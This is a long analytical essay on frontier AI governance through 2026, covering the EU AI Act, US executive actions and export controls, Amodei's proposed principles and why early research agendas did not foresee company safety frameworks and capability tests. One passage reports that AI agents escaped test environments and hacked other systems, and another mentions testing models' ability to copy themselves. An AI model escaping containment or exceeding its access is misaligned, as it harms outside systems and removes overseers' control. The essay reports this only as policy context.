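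That chapter covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under it, each company needs a framework with several risk tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond current models, and the company has to estimate when its models will reach it. The company should continue developing or selling a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it normally needs outside evaluators as well as its own tests. It must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

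This comes much closer than anything in American law to the whole sequence of test, threshold and decision. The company still proposes what counts as acceptable, but an official can now disagree. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

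The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking them how they contained and tested their models.

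The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and some lawyers think the exemption covers tests of unreleased models. Early company frameworks had the same weakness. The duty to report incidents is also unclear. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute blames this at least partly on doubt about which incidents the law covers. An investigation could settle both questions, though probably not quickly.

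China began requiring pre-release assessments earlier than any of these governments. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that might influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. The rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and the paper recommends that China also require safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks. China therefore had the firmest state control over release but had done less than California to regulate the dangers that frameworks address.

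### Three tests of state control

The securitisation that Dafoe discussed in 2018 combines security motives, secrecy and state control, but these can occur separately. Governments license civil nuclear power stations and inspect them closely, for instance, but private firms build many of them and much of the science is public.

Three questions are therefore useful for each American intervention of 2026. Did the government control the work, that is, decide what a company could research, train or release? Did it close the work to outsiders? Did it treat the work as a security matter? A government can do all three and still leave companies to build the models.

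### The order of 2 June

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to AI regulation. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected partners. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. According to PPC Land, a draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine such models before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

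The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Investors and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had objected to the longer period. A company may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones the order covers. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval.

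PPC Land describes Trump's order as a voluntary version of Biden's. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because it calls for companies to provide the model itself, while Biden's required them to report test results.

O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, collected reactions to the order. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all called it an important step. Londono, the Cato analyst who later welcomed the September accord, was glad that it was voluntary but worried about giving so much discretion to the director of the NSA. He thought the government might use that discretion against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the right parts for a system of oversight but should have made them compulsory, since a careless company can decline to take part.

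The order treats advanced AI as a security matter, since an intelligence agency chooses the models. Some of the testing is closed because the benchmarks are secret, but the order does not restrict research or publication. As written, it gives the government no control over what companies train or release.

### Two models withdrawn

On 10 June Amodei published an essay asking for more than the order offered. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days later the government stopped the use of his company's two most advanced models, but without the kind of process he had in mind.

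The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally prevent companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. American law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish who was American.

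The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the models themselves frightened officials very much. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over how the armed forces could use Claude. In February the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge blocked the designation in March on the grounds that it was retaliation for Anthropic's speech. This history made it reasonable to suspect that the June directive was partly a punishment.

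But OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, soon received similar treatment. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted. It had acted under pressure from the administration, and it said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from this that Anthropic was not a special case. The feud may still explain why Anthropic lost models it had already released, while OpenAI only had to release its own more slowly.

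The export directive is the clearest example of closure in 2026. For almost three weeks it legally barred all foreigners from using the two models, and in practice no customer could use them. It also meets the security test, because officials justified it on those grounds. It controlled who could use the models, but not what Anthropic researched or trained next. It may still have disrupted the company's research, since some staff lost access.

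The question of closure had come up earlier with Mythos. When the European Commission wanted access to the model, Anthropic reportedly told it that this required American permission. The two sides reached an agreement on 1 June, but the American government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments.

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it may release a product. The June order explicitly rejects licensing, but several commentators concluded that companies now needed permission anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had in effect made approval compulsory, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. Conner (2026) made the same case in October in *The Many Open Questions*, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created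 a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only.

An example with invented numbers shows how a voluntary scheme can have this effect. Suppose waiting for the government costs a company $30 million in lost sales, while a forced withdrawal after release would cost $120 million in lost sales, refunds and damaged customer relationships. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 30/120, or 25%. Few companies would have put the chance that high before 12 June, but afterwards they could not easily dismiss a risk of that size, even though the wording of the order had not changed.

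The main legal objection, published in Just Security, is that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. That is probably right about an open permit system. But export controls already have a basis in statute, and no court ruled on the June directive before the department lifted it. A company with a new model to sell may prefer three weeks of delay to a long lawsuit against the government.

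Licensing also usually comes with published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October Conner still could not find out which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether participating companies could share their models with other governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* had called this pattern of separate interventions without clear rules "shadow AI policy" in June.

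"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what Anthropic and OpenAI experienced in June, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it was. The government had something closer to an occasional veto, which it could use before or after release. That is still control over release, but companies had not planned for it when they wrote their frameworks, because a company could pass all its own tests and still be stopped from offering the model.

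### A request about cryptography

At the end of November Anthropic published a new attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

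They replied in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody could assume that the discoveries would stay in one country or a few laboratories.

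This request, though only a request, goes further towards state control than the June interventions because it concerned what the companies could investigate rather than who could use a finished model. If the companies had agreed in full, an intelligence agency would have had a say in who did the research and how. As of 5 December, the government had apparently not obtained this control. It had obtained some secrecy, because the companies were withholding results they might otherwise have published, although they may well have done this without being asked.

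The government would find it harder to impose secrecy by law. The First Amendment protects research publications as speech, so classifying AI research the way nuclear weapons research is classified might require officials to ban publications in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Private agreement with a handful of companies avoids that problem, but it works only while few companies can make such discoveries.

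### The forecast of a government project

The expectation that the state would lead persisted after 2018. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made it much more specific in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, forecasting that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research themselves, which might compress years of progress into months and give whoever led a decisive military advantage. He thought the companies' security was far too weak to keep such systems from Chinese spies. He expected that once officials understood this, they would not leave what he saw as the most powerful weapon ever built to a start-up in San Francisco. The government would bring the leading labs together and move a few hundred of their best researchers to a secure site. He thought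 it could do this without seizing the companies, perhaps through a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which private firms do the work under close government direction.

This goes well beyond Dafoe, who had written about governments taking over leadership only as a possibility to prepare for. Some officials liked the idea. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

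Others thought the forecast was wrong, or that the project would be a mistake. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that outright nationalisation was unlikely and that the government would gradually increase its influence over the labs through many smaller legal and commercial levers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), feared that a single project would concentrate too much power and might intensify a race with China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would probably try to sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI.

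Events in 2026 support part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. A model with alarming cyber abilities changed the mood in Washington within weeks, and officials turned to the security agencies. But there was no public sign that the government was merging the labs or moving their researchers to a guarded site. The companies still trained, owned and sold the models. Two more modest efforts came closest to state development. The Pentagon was seeking nearly $30 billion for its own AI infrastructure, and the Department of Energy had begun a programme in late 2025 to train models for scientific research, with help from companies.

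Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast could still prove correct. So far, Cheng and Katzke have described the direction better. Export controls, customer vetting and a quiet request from the NSA are ways to influence a private company without taking it over. They could also be early steps towards a takeover, and outsiders in December 2026 would have struggled to tell the difference.

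### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published an outline for a federal law. He warned that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because one careless company is enough to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his principles:

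1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or begins to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
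4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) put the waiting period at 60 to 90 days in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They also report that on the same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

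The first three principles would make compulsory what companies had already tried voluntarily. The second also answers the complaint about June, since it would replace an unexplained order with a procedure that a company could follow and challenge. The last two are new in kind. A government that could stop a training run, or set the pace of a whole industry, would control the work much more directly than the Trump administration did in 2026. Amodei would leave the building of models to companies, though, and he wants outsiders to see more of what happens inside them. (He does want some things kept secret, mainly from China, including model weights and the methods behind them.)

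Some people who favour regulation doubt how firmly Anthropic stands behind such proposals. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic suggested a federal law requiring companies to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. An agency could block risky models, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that it might even make dangerous models harder to keep off the market than under existing law.

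Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June ideas into legal language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pace were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything a company hopes for, but thought that starting with weak terms was a bad sign. Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger than the draft as Hashim describes it, though principles are easier to write than a bill.

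A law became more likely when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Their leaders have promised to make AI a priority from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override the veto.

### The charge of regulatory capture

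David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their own rules to suit themselves. He argued that risk assessments, tests and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly a lab with one main family of models. He also argued that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

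Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. But a law can exempt the smaller company, as California and New York did by setting their threshold at $500 million in revenue. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, so a law based on them would affect Sacks's small custom models only if Congress defined frontier models too broadly. A growing rival just above the threshold would have a stronger complaint, since the same $20 million would be 4% of its revenue.

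It would also be odd for a leading company to seek a limit on the pace of frontier AI development if it only wanted to protect its position, because such a limit restrains the leader most and gives the others time to catch up. The limit could still help Anthropic if the law slowed every company equally and so preserved their current ranking, which Amodei's outline does not rule out.

Sacks prefers to rely on the companies and the courts. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September he said safety was the developers' responsibility and public fear of AI was becoming a panic. He opposed a system of approvals and wanted product liability to discipline companies by making them pay for the harm their models did. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict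 liability, under rules that apply from 9 December. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how. It works less well for the extreme harms that safety frameworks address, because no company could pay for tens of thousands of deaths, and a court can act only after they have happened.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover small models, whereas Sacks attacked Amodei's plan because it might burden them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates share some of Newsom's concern, especially about models that anyone can download and modify. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would exclude those models, and the companies that release them would still decide for themselves how much to test.

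## Why the agendas did not predict governance by companies and tests

Governments gained new powers over AI in 2025 and 2026, but their laws still rely largely on tests and thresholds that companies devised. The early agendas describe only parts of this arrangement. The table shows which of the three grades of foresight applies to each of the four instruments.

| Instrument | Question raised | Priority given | Mechanism described |
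|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes. Dafoe asked in a footnote how companies govern themselves | No | In part. Brundage asked whether developers should agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes. Dafoe discussed evaluation time and capability indicators | No | In part. He compared testing AI to testing a drug, but tied no result to a decision |
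| AI safety institute | In part. Dafoe proposed an international agency to set safety standards | A little. He thought it almost certainly worth pursuing, but gave it a few lines | No. He did not describe the agency as testing models |
| Voluntary commitment | Yes. Dafoe pointed to the Partnership on AI and to measures companies had already taken | No | No. Nobody listed what companies should promise a government |

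Dafoe's agenda did include a section on measuring AI capabilities. He wanted figures for each important organisation and country, and noted that researchers were especially trying to find out how far China had come. Such figures help a strategist compare rivals, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model could do in the wrong hands.

Several explanations for these grades are plausible, and they conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Some may explain why companies kept building the most advanced AI, others why policy came to rely on tests, and others only why researchers in 2018 focused on other topics.

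### Nuclear history and international relations

Nuclear weapons were the obvious precedent for a technology that might endanger everyone, and governments built and owned them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that a 1946 American law gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material. Private parties had little say in nuclear governance afterwards. A researcher reasoning from this case will probably expect states to take charge of advanced AI too.

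Dafoe had studied relations between great powers before he turned to AI, and his historical examples included the Baruch Plan and the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. The comparison with nuclear arms control has remained popular. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has presented the Baruch Plan as a precedent for managing AI and other new technologies. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

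Vermeer identifies at least two differences that the comparison leaves out. Military uses dominated the debate about nuclear technology, whereas commercial uses have driven AI. Nuclear inspectors also look for physical things, such as fissile material and missiles, while AI developers produce code and model weights. Vermeer finds genetic engineering more similar to AI in some respects. In that field, private researchers lead development, often warn of the risks themselves, and look to national and international bodies for guiding principles.

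However, Jade Leung saw the importance of companies despite her training in international relations. She worked in Dafoe's group and wrote an Oxford doctorate in the subject, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), which looked for a recurring pattern in the politics of technologies that matter both to the economy and to national security. GovAI's summary, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, lists three actors in her model: the state, firms and researchers. In a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), she argued that companies were better suited than governments to solve collective action problems around AI and had the right incentives to do so. (In a collective action problem, everyone gains if all show restraint, but each gains by not showing it.) People could also use a nuclear analogy without overlooking companies, as Altman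 did while he headed one.

Dafoe's own theory of technology better explains his interest in races. In a second interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published in 2025, he argued that a new technology creates new options, and military and economic competition forces people to take them. His main example was Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms and avoided the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and powerful cannon, and after 15 years of upheaval Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

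On this theory, a company can hold back only as long as its rivals let it, so a researcher should study the rivalry before studying the company's rules. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its central promise in 2026. Dafoe's background may explain how he divided his attention, but this theory gave him a better reason than a habit of thinking about bombs.

### Nothing yet to test

In 2018 Dafoe described AI systems as narrow. They failed, for example, at Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense. (A typical one: the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?)

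Developers of a narrow system choose its one task and so rarely have to search for hidden abilities, but developers of a large language model don't choose most of its abilities and often don't know them in advance. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, writes that the leading labs enlarge their models, observe what emerges and adjust. Because what emerges can surprise them, developers need to test for dangerous capabilities.

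Dafoe discussed general AI at length, which weakens this explanation somewhat. But he mostly considered two possibilities, that many specialised systems would transform the world first or that a general system would arrive and rapidly speed up progress at almost everything. GPT-3 and GPT-4 fitted neither description, because they could discuss almost any subject but made many mistakes. (Dafoe did acknowledge in a footnote that a general system might reason less well than an adult.) Companies sold such models for years before any model came close to posing the worst dangers, and testers used the time to develop their methods. Someone who expected all the dangerous abilities to arrive at once would have had little use for a series of thresholds.

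The lack of a general model to test largely explains why nobody described an evaluation in detail, but it is a weaker explanation for why hardly anyone put testing near the top of an agenda. Dafoe was able to compare AI testing with drug trials even without such a model.

### Private money for a project the size of a state's

Readers could have foreseen from the trends in Dafoe's footnotes that training leading AI systems would become enormously expensive. He cited an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computing power used to train these systems was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing almost elevenfold a year (2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8). He also cited a finding that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every three to five years. If it doubled every four years, it grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.2). The cost of training a leading system would then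 rise about ninefold a year (10.8 / 1.2 = 9). At that rate, if training a leading system cost $1 million in 2018, training one in 2021 would cost about $729 million.

Someone who believed those figures could reasonably have expected that only governments would be able to pay. Costs did rise steeply. The 2024 AI Index estimated that the computing power for BERT-Large, a leading language model of 2018, cost about $3,300, while that for Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, cost about $191 million. This comparison holds only for language models, since some game-playing systems of 2018 cost far more than BERT-Large. Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

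Companies and private investors funded AI development. Kim contrasts this with the early internet, which began in 1969 as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built its technical foundations, while private investors waited to see whether anyone could make money from it. AI's commercial potential was visible early, and a few companies already had the data and staff, and later had the computers too. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024.

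This should not have surprised researchers very much. In 2017 Alphabet spent more than twice the budget of the US National Science Foundation on research and development, and Dafoe listed a radical increase in investment among the possible causes of rapid progress.

Who pays for a technology also doesn't determine who governs it. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments did not build competing research programmes but did decide which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show they were safe. Private capital therefore explains why companies kept building AI, but not why they also wrote the rules.

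### From the laboratory to the customer

Dafoe noted that if a system costs much more to develop than to run, its owner can deploy it on a massive scale as soon as it works. He presented this as one way progress might be sudden, but it also describes a commercial launch. In a day, a company can take a model used by a few hundred employees and release it to millions of strangers, some of whom will want to misuse it. The launch is therefore an obvious time to check what the model can do. A secret military programme would have no such moment. In open research the closest equivalent is publication, and early writers did discuss whether researchers should publish less.

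In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that Google typically releases a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a small group of trusted testers, then to larger groups and finally to the public. He treated this gradual release as the main protection against dangers that tests miss. Google does not publish the weights of its most advanced models, so it can still add safeguards or change a model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A company that publishes the weights loses this option, because others will have saved copies.

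The best explanation for why companies put their first tests just before release is that they sell access to their models. This timing was convenient, but it left a gap, because several of the incidents of 2026 happened before release. Customers also never force a company to consider whether its internal use of a model is safe.

### Slow governments, or unwilling ones

When ChatGPT appeared, neither the European Union nor Congress had a law ready, and officials knew less than the companies did. Kim argues that a government with no part in building a technology loses both influence over it and knowledge of where it is going. On this account, companies and pledges filled a gap because legislators were too slow and knew too little.

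Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject this account in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They call it the "law-lag narrative", a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff. Since at least 2017, governments had been publishing AI strategies, many of which included funding to commercialize research, and Britain offered tax breaks. Governments also set up advisory bodies, which wrote unenforceable principles.

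Companies had many seats on these bodies. At least 26 of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group had ties to large technology companies, and a Google senior vice president co-chaired an American committee. The first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, partly because of lobbying by those companies. Doezema and Frahm therefore see self-governance as something governments chose.

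They are more convincing about rules than about money. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, less than the estimated cost of the computing power for Gemini Ultra alone. But governments could act quickly when they wanted to. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year Senator Wiener introduced it, though the governor vetoed it. Slowness explains the first months after ChatGPT fairly well, but unwillingness explains more of what followed, at least in the United States.

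The British government did lack expertise, however, and had to recruit technical staff before it could test any models. It still needed the companies to provide the models.

### Rules that suited the companies

A company that writes its own rules can choose requirements it expects to meet, and may also persuade legislators that no law is needed. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quoted in The New Atlantis, argued in 2019 that companies take part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent regulation.

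Some evidence supports this. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and when Stelling and her co-authors assessed companies' safety frameworks, the median company scored only 18%. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin told Dafoe that nearly all the AI companies said they wanted binding rules but had yet to lobby for a law that would cost them much.

Dafoe said he would not put it so starkly. After Google signed the White House commitments, he said, its staff listed every promise, spelled out what each one meant and organised work to keep it. He denied that Google DeepMind's safety framework was just talk and called it a form of "proto-regulation" that could later constrain the industry significantly. In his view, the companies were offering a first guess at how governance might work and inviting governments, academics and non-profits to join in. He also said that having a separate framework for each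 company would benefit neither the companies nor society.

Dafoe works for Google, so this is partly a defence of his employer. Still, California, New York and the EU later turned parts of the frameworks into legal duties.

Self-interest explains why companies make vague promises better than it explains why they adopt tests. A company that only wanted a good reputation could have published ethical principles, as more than 80 organisations had done by 2020. A dangerous-capability test is riskier to adopt because its result can delay a product, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026.

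### Researchers who joined the labs

Dafoe thanked 39 people in his agenda. He and several of them later worked on the instruments that the agenda had largely left out.

| Person | Work in early 2018 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford | Frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Researcher in Dafoe's programme | OpenAI, then chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute |
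| Miles Brundage | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute | Policy research at OpenAI |
| Holden Karnofsky | Led the Open Philanthropy Project | Argued for conditional safety commitments, then joined Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Safety research at OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Safety research at OpenAI | Google DeepMind, then chief scientist of Britain's institute |
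| Jan Leike | Safety research at DeepMind | OpenAI, then Anthropic |

Company frameworks and tests may be better understood as something the researchers went on to build than as something they failed to predict. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally advising DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and joined because he could do more from inside, where he would understand the decisions they faced. He thinks history depends greatly on who is present at critical moments and what ideas they bring. His team at Google DeepMind worked on dangerous-capability evaluations, which led to the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

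*Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective by a member of the AI safety community, describes a plan the writer remembers from 2024. The community would buy time with voluntary conditional commitments, meanwhile use AI to help with safety research, and turn the results into technical and political solutions. It would invest heavily in Anthropic, partly as a place to try out the commitments. It would also develop evaluations, because the commitments depended on them and the results might persuade politicians to act. According to the retrospective, the community largely carried out this plan, but many of its governance plans failed. A commenter objected that this was the plan of one group, associated with the research centre Constellation, and that others in the field had different plans.

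The careers in the table also count against the idea that Oxford researchers created governance by companies. Amodei, Irving and Leike already worked at labs when Dafoe thanked them, so ideas may well have passed from the labs to the agenda. Dafoe also left company self-governance to a footnote, which he would hardly have done if he had planned in 2018 to build company frameworks. The field's influence seems to date mainly from after 2020, when some of its members had moved into companies and could see what the new models did. That influence helps to explain the form the instruments took, but the 2018 agendas were not plans for them.

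### Comparing the explanations

In 2018 technology companies were already rich, legislatures were already slow, and companies already preferred to set their own rules. Yet no company had a safety framework or tested its models for dangerous capabilities as companies later did. These three conditions therefore cannot explain on their own why those practices emerged.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a general model, in 2020, and by 2023 companies were selling such models to the public. But Anthropic did not publish the first safety framework until September 2023. In between, models also became much more capable, ChatGPT alarmed officials, and researchers at ARC Evals and elsewhere worked out how to run the tests. This work on testing is the strongest evidence that the field shaped the outcome.

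If a government had built GPT-4, its officials would not have known what the model could do either, and they would have had to test it. They would have had much less reason to publish thresholds, and no reason to sign voluntary commitments, because they would have been making them to themselves. General models therefore seem to explain the need for capability tests under almost any owner. Published frameworks and voluntary commitments also require a private owner and a government that is unable or unwilling to give orders.

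AI development stayed in companies mostly because private investors funded it and companies hoped to sell a product. The rules were voluntary and often vague because governments were slow or reluctant to act and such rules suited the companies. The nuclear precedent and Dafoe's theory of competition influenced what researchers paid attention to but had little effect on what investors or legislators did.

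### China

China has most of the same conditions. Companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek develop general models and offer them to the public. But less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, the government required many of them to register their models and pass a security assessment, instead of leaving them free to decide what to test before a release. Private development therefore does not lead to self-governance by itself.

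Zhang and colleagues describe a national standard from April 2025 that sets criteria for these assessments. It covers 31 categories of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of individual rights. Most of these differ from the dangers covered in American safety frameworks.

For the most extreme dangers, China has relied more on voluntary measures. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update also mentioned the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

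Also in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework that other developers could adopt. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning that stronger protection is needed, and "red lines", beyond which a developer may have to stop developing or releasing the model. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, was among the people Dafoe had thanked in 2018, so some of the resemblance to Western frameworks may come from shared contacts.

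The comparison suggests that general models lead to testing under different kinds of government, and that the state's authority determines who can require the tests and what they cover. It also weakens the claim that AI moved too fast for any government to regulate. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites the idea of a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power that once belonged to states. This idea describes the United States in 2023 better than it describes China.

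Dafoe asked in 2018, with an economic race in mind, how much China gained from its ability to direct its economy, collect and share citizens' data, and keep foreign competitors out. He could have asked the same question about regulation, because a state that can keep a company out of its market can also require it to submit a model for testing.

### Was there much of a failure?

A defender of the agendas can argue that there is little to explain, because Dafoe's questions were about a later stage of AI governance. He asked what would happen if governments came to see general AI as a critical military or economic asset, and for most of the period after 2018 they did not treat it that way. In 2026 the American government began to restrict who could use certain models and asked companies to pause research on cryptography. Dafoe had asked how companies would regard their government's involvement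 and what they could do about it, which is very close to the problem Anthropic faced that June.

Leung's work also supports the defence, because it shows that at least one member of Dafoe's small group had seen the importance of company governance. In her 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, she argued that companies should lead, although she was arguing for what they should do more than predicting thresholds and tests. The abstract of another talk, talks.cam's *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, named the biggest governments and technology firms as the most likely developers. A commenter on an online copy of the 2018 talk later suggested a narrower role for companies. The commenter thought they were probably best placed to help develop standards that legislators could use, but that their other incentives might outweigh their reasons to act in the public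 interest. This describes fairly well what happened with California's SB 53.

The defence is convincing about state control but weaker about everything else. A conditional question cannot turn out false, so it deserves less credit than a prediction when its condition comes true. Dafoe also skipped a long and important stage. From 2023, companies decided which tests were good enough for the world's most capable models, and most governments had few ways to overrule them. Studying that stage would also have helped researchers prepare for state control, because governments later took over much of what companies had built during it.

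Dafoe also had reason to look beyond tests because he saw dangers in AI other than misuse and accidents, the two usual categories. In 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot described "structural risks", which arise from the situation in which people use a technology, and he explained them again to 80,000 Hours. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the weapons had no design fault and legitimate leaders controlled them, but the rivalry between their countries still pushed those leaders towards nuclear war.

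His other example was the railway. According to some historians, railways gave an advantage to whichever country mobilised its army first, and the timetables made mobilisation very hard to stop. An engineer could not have discovered this by inspecting the rails and trains. Similarly, a company could test a model thoroughly, find it safe and release it, and the model might still make a war between great powers more likely. Dafoe said such risks need a response from governments, acting together where the risks cross borders. Tests and company frameworks could not have resolved his questions about international security, which he had introduced as potentially the most important in AI politics.
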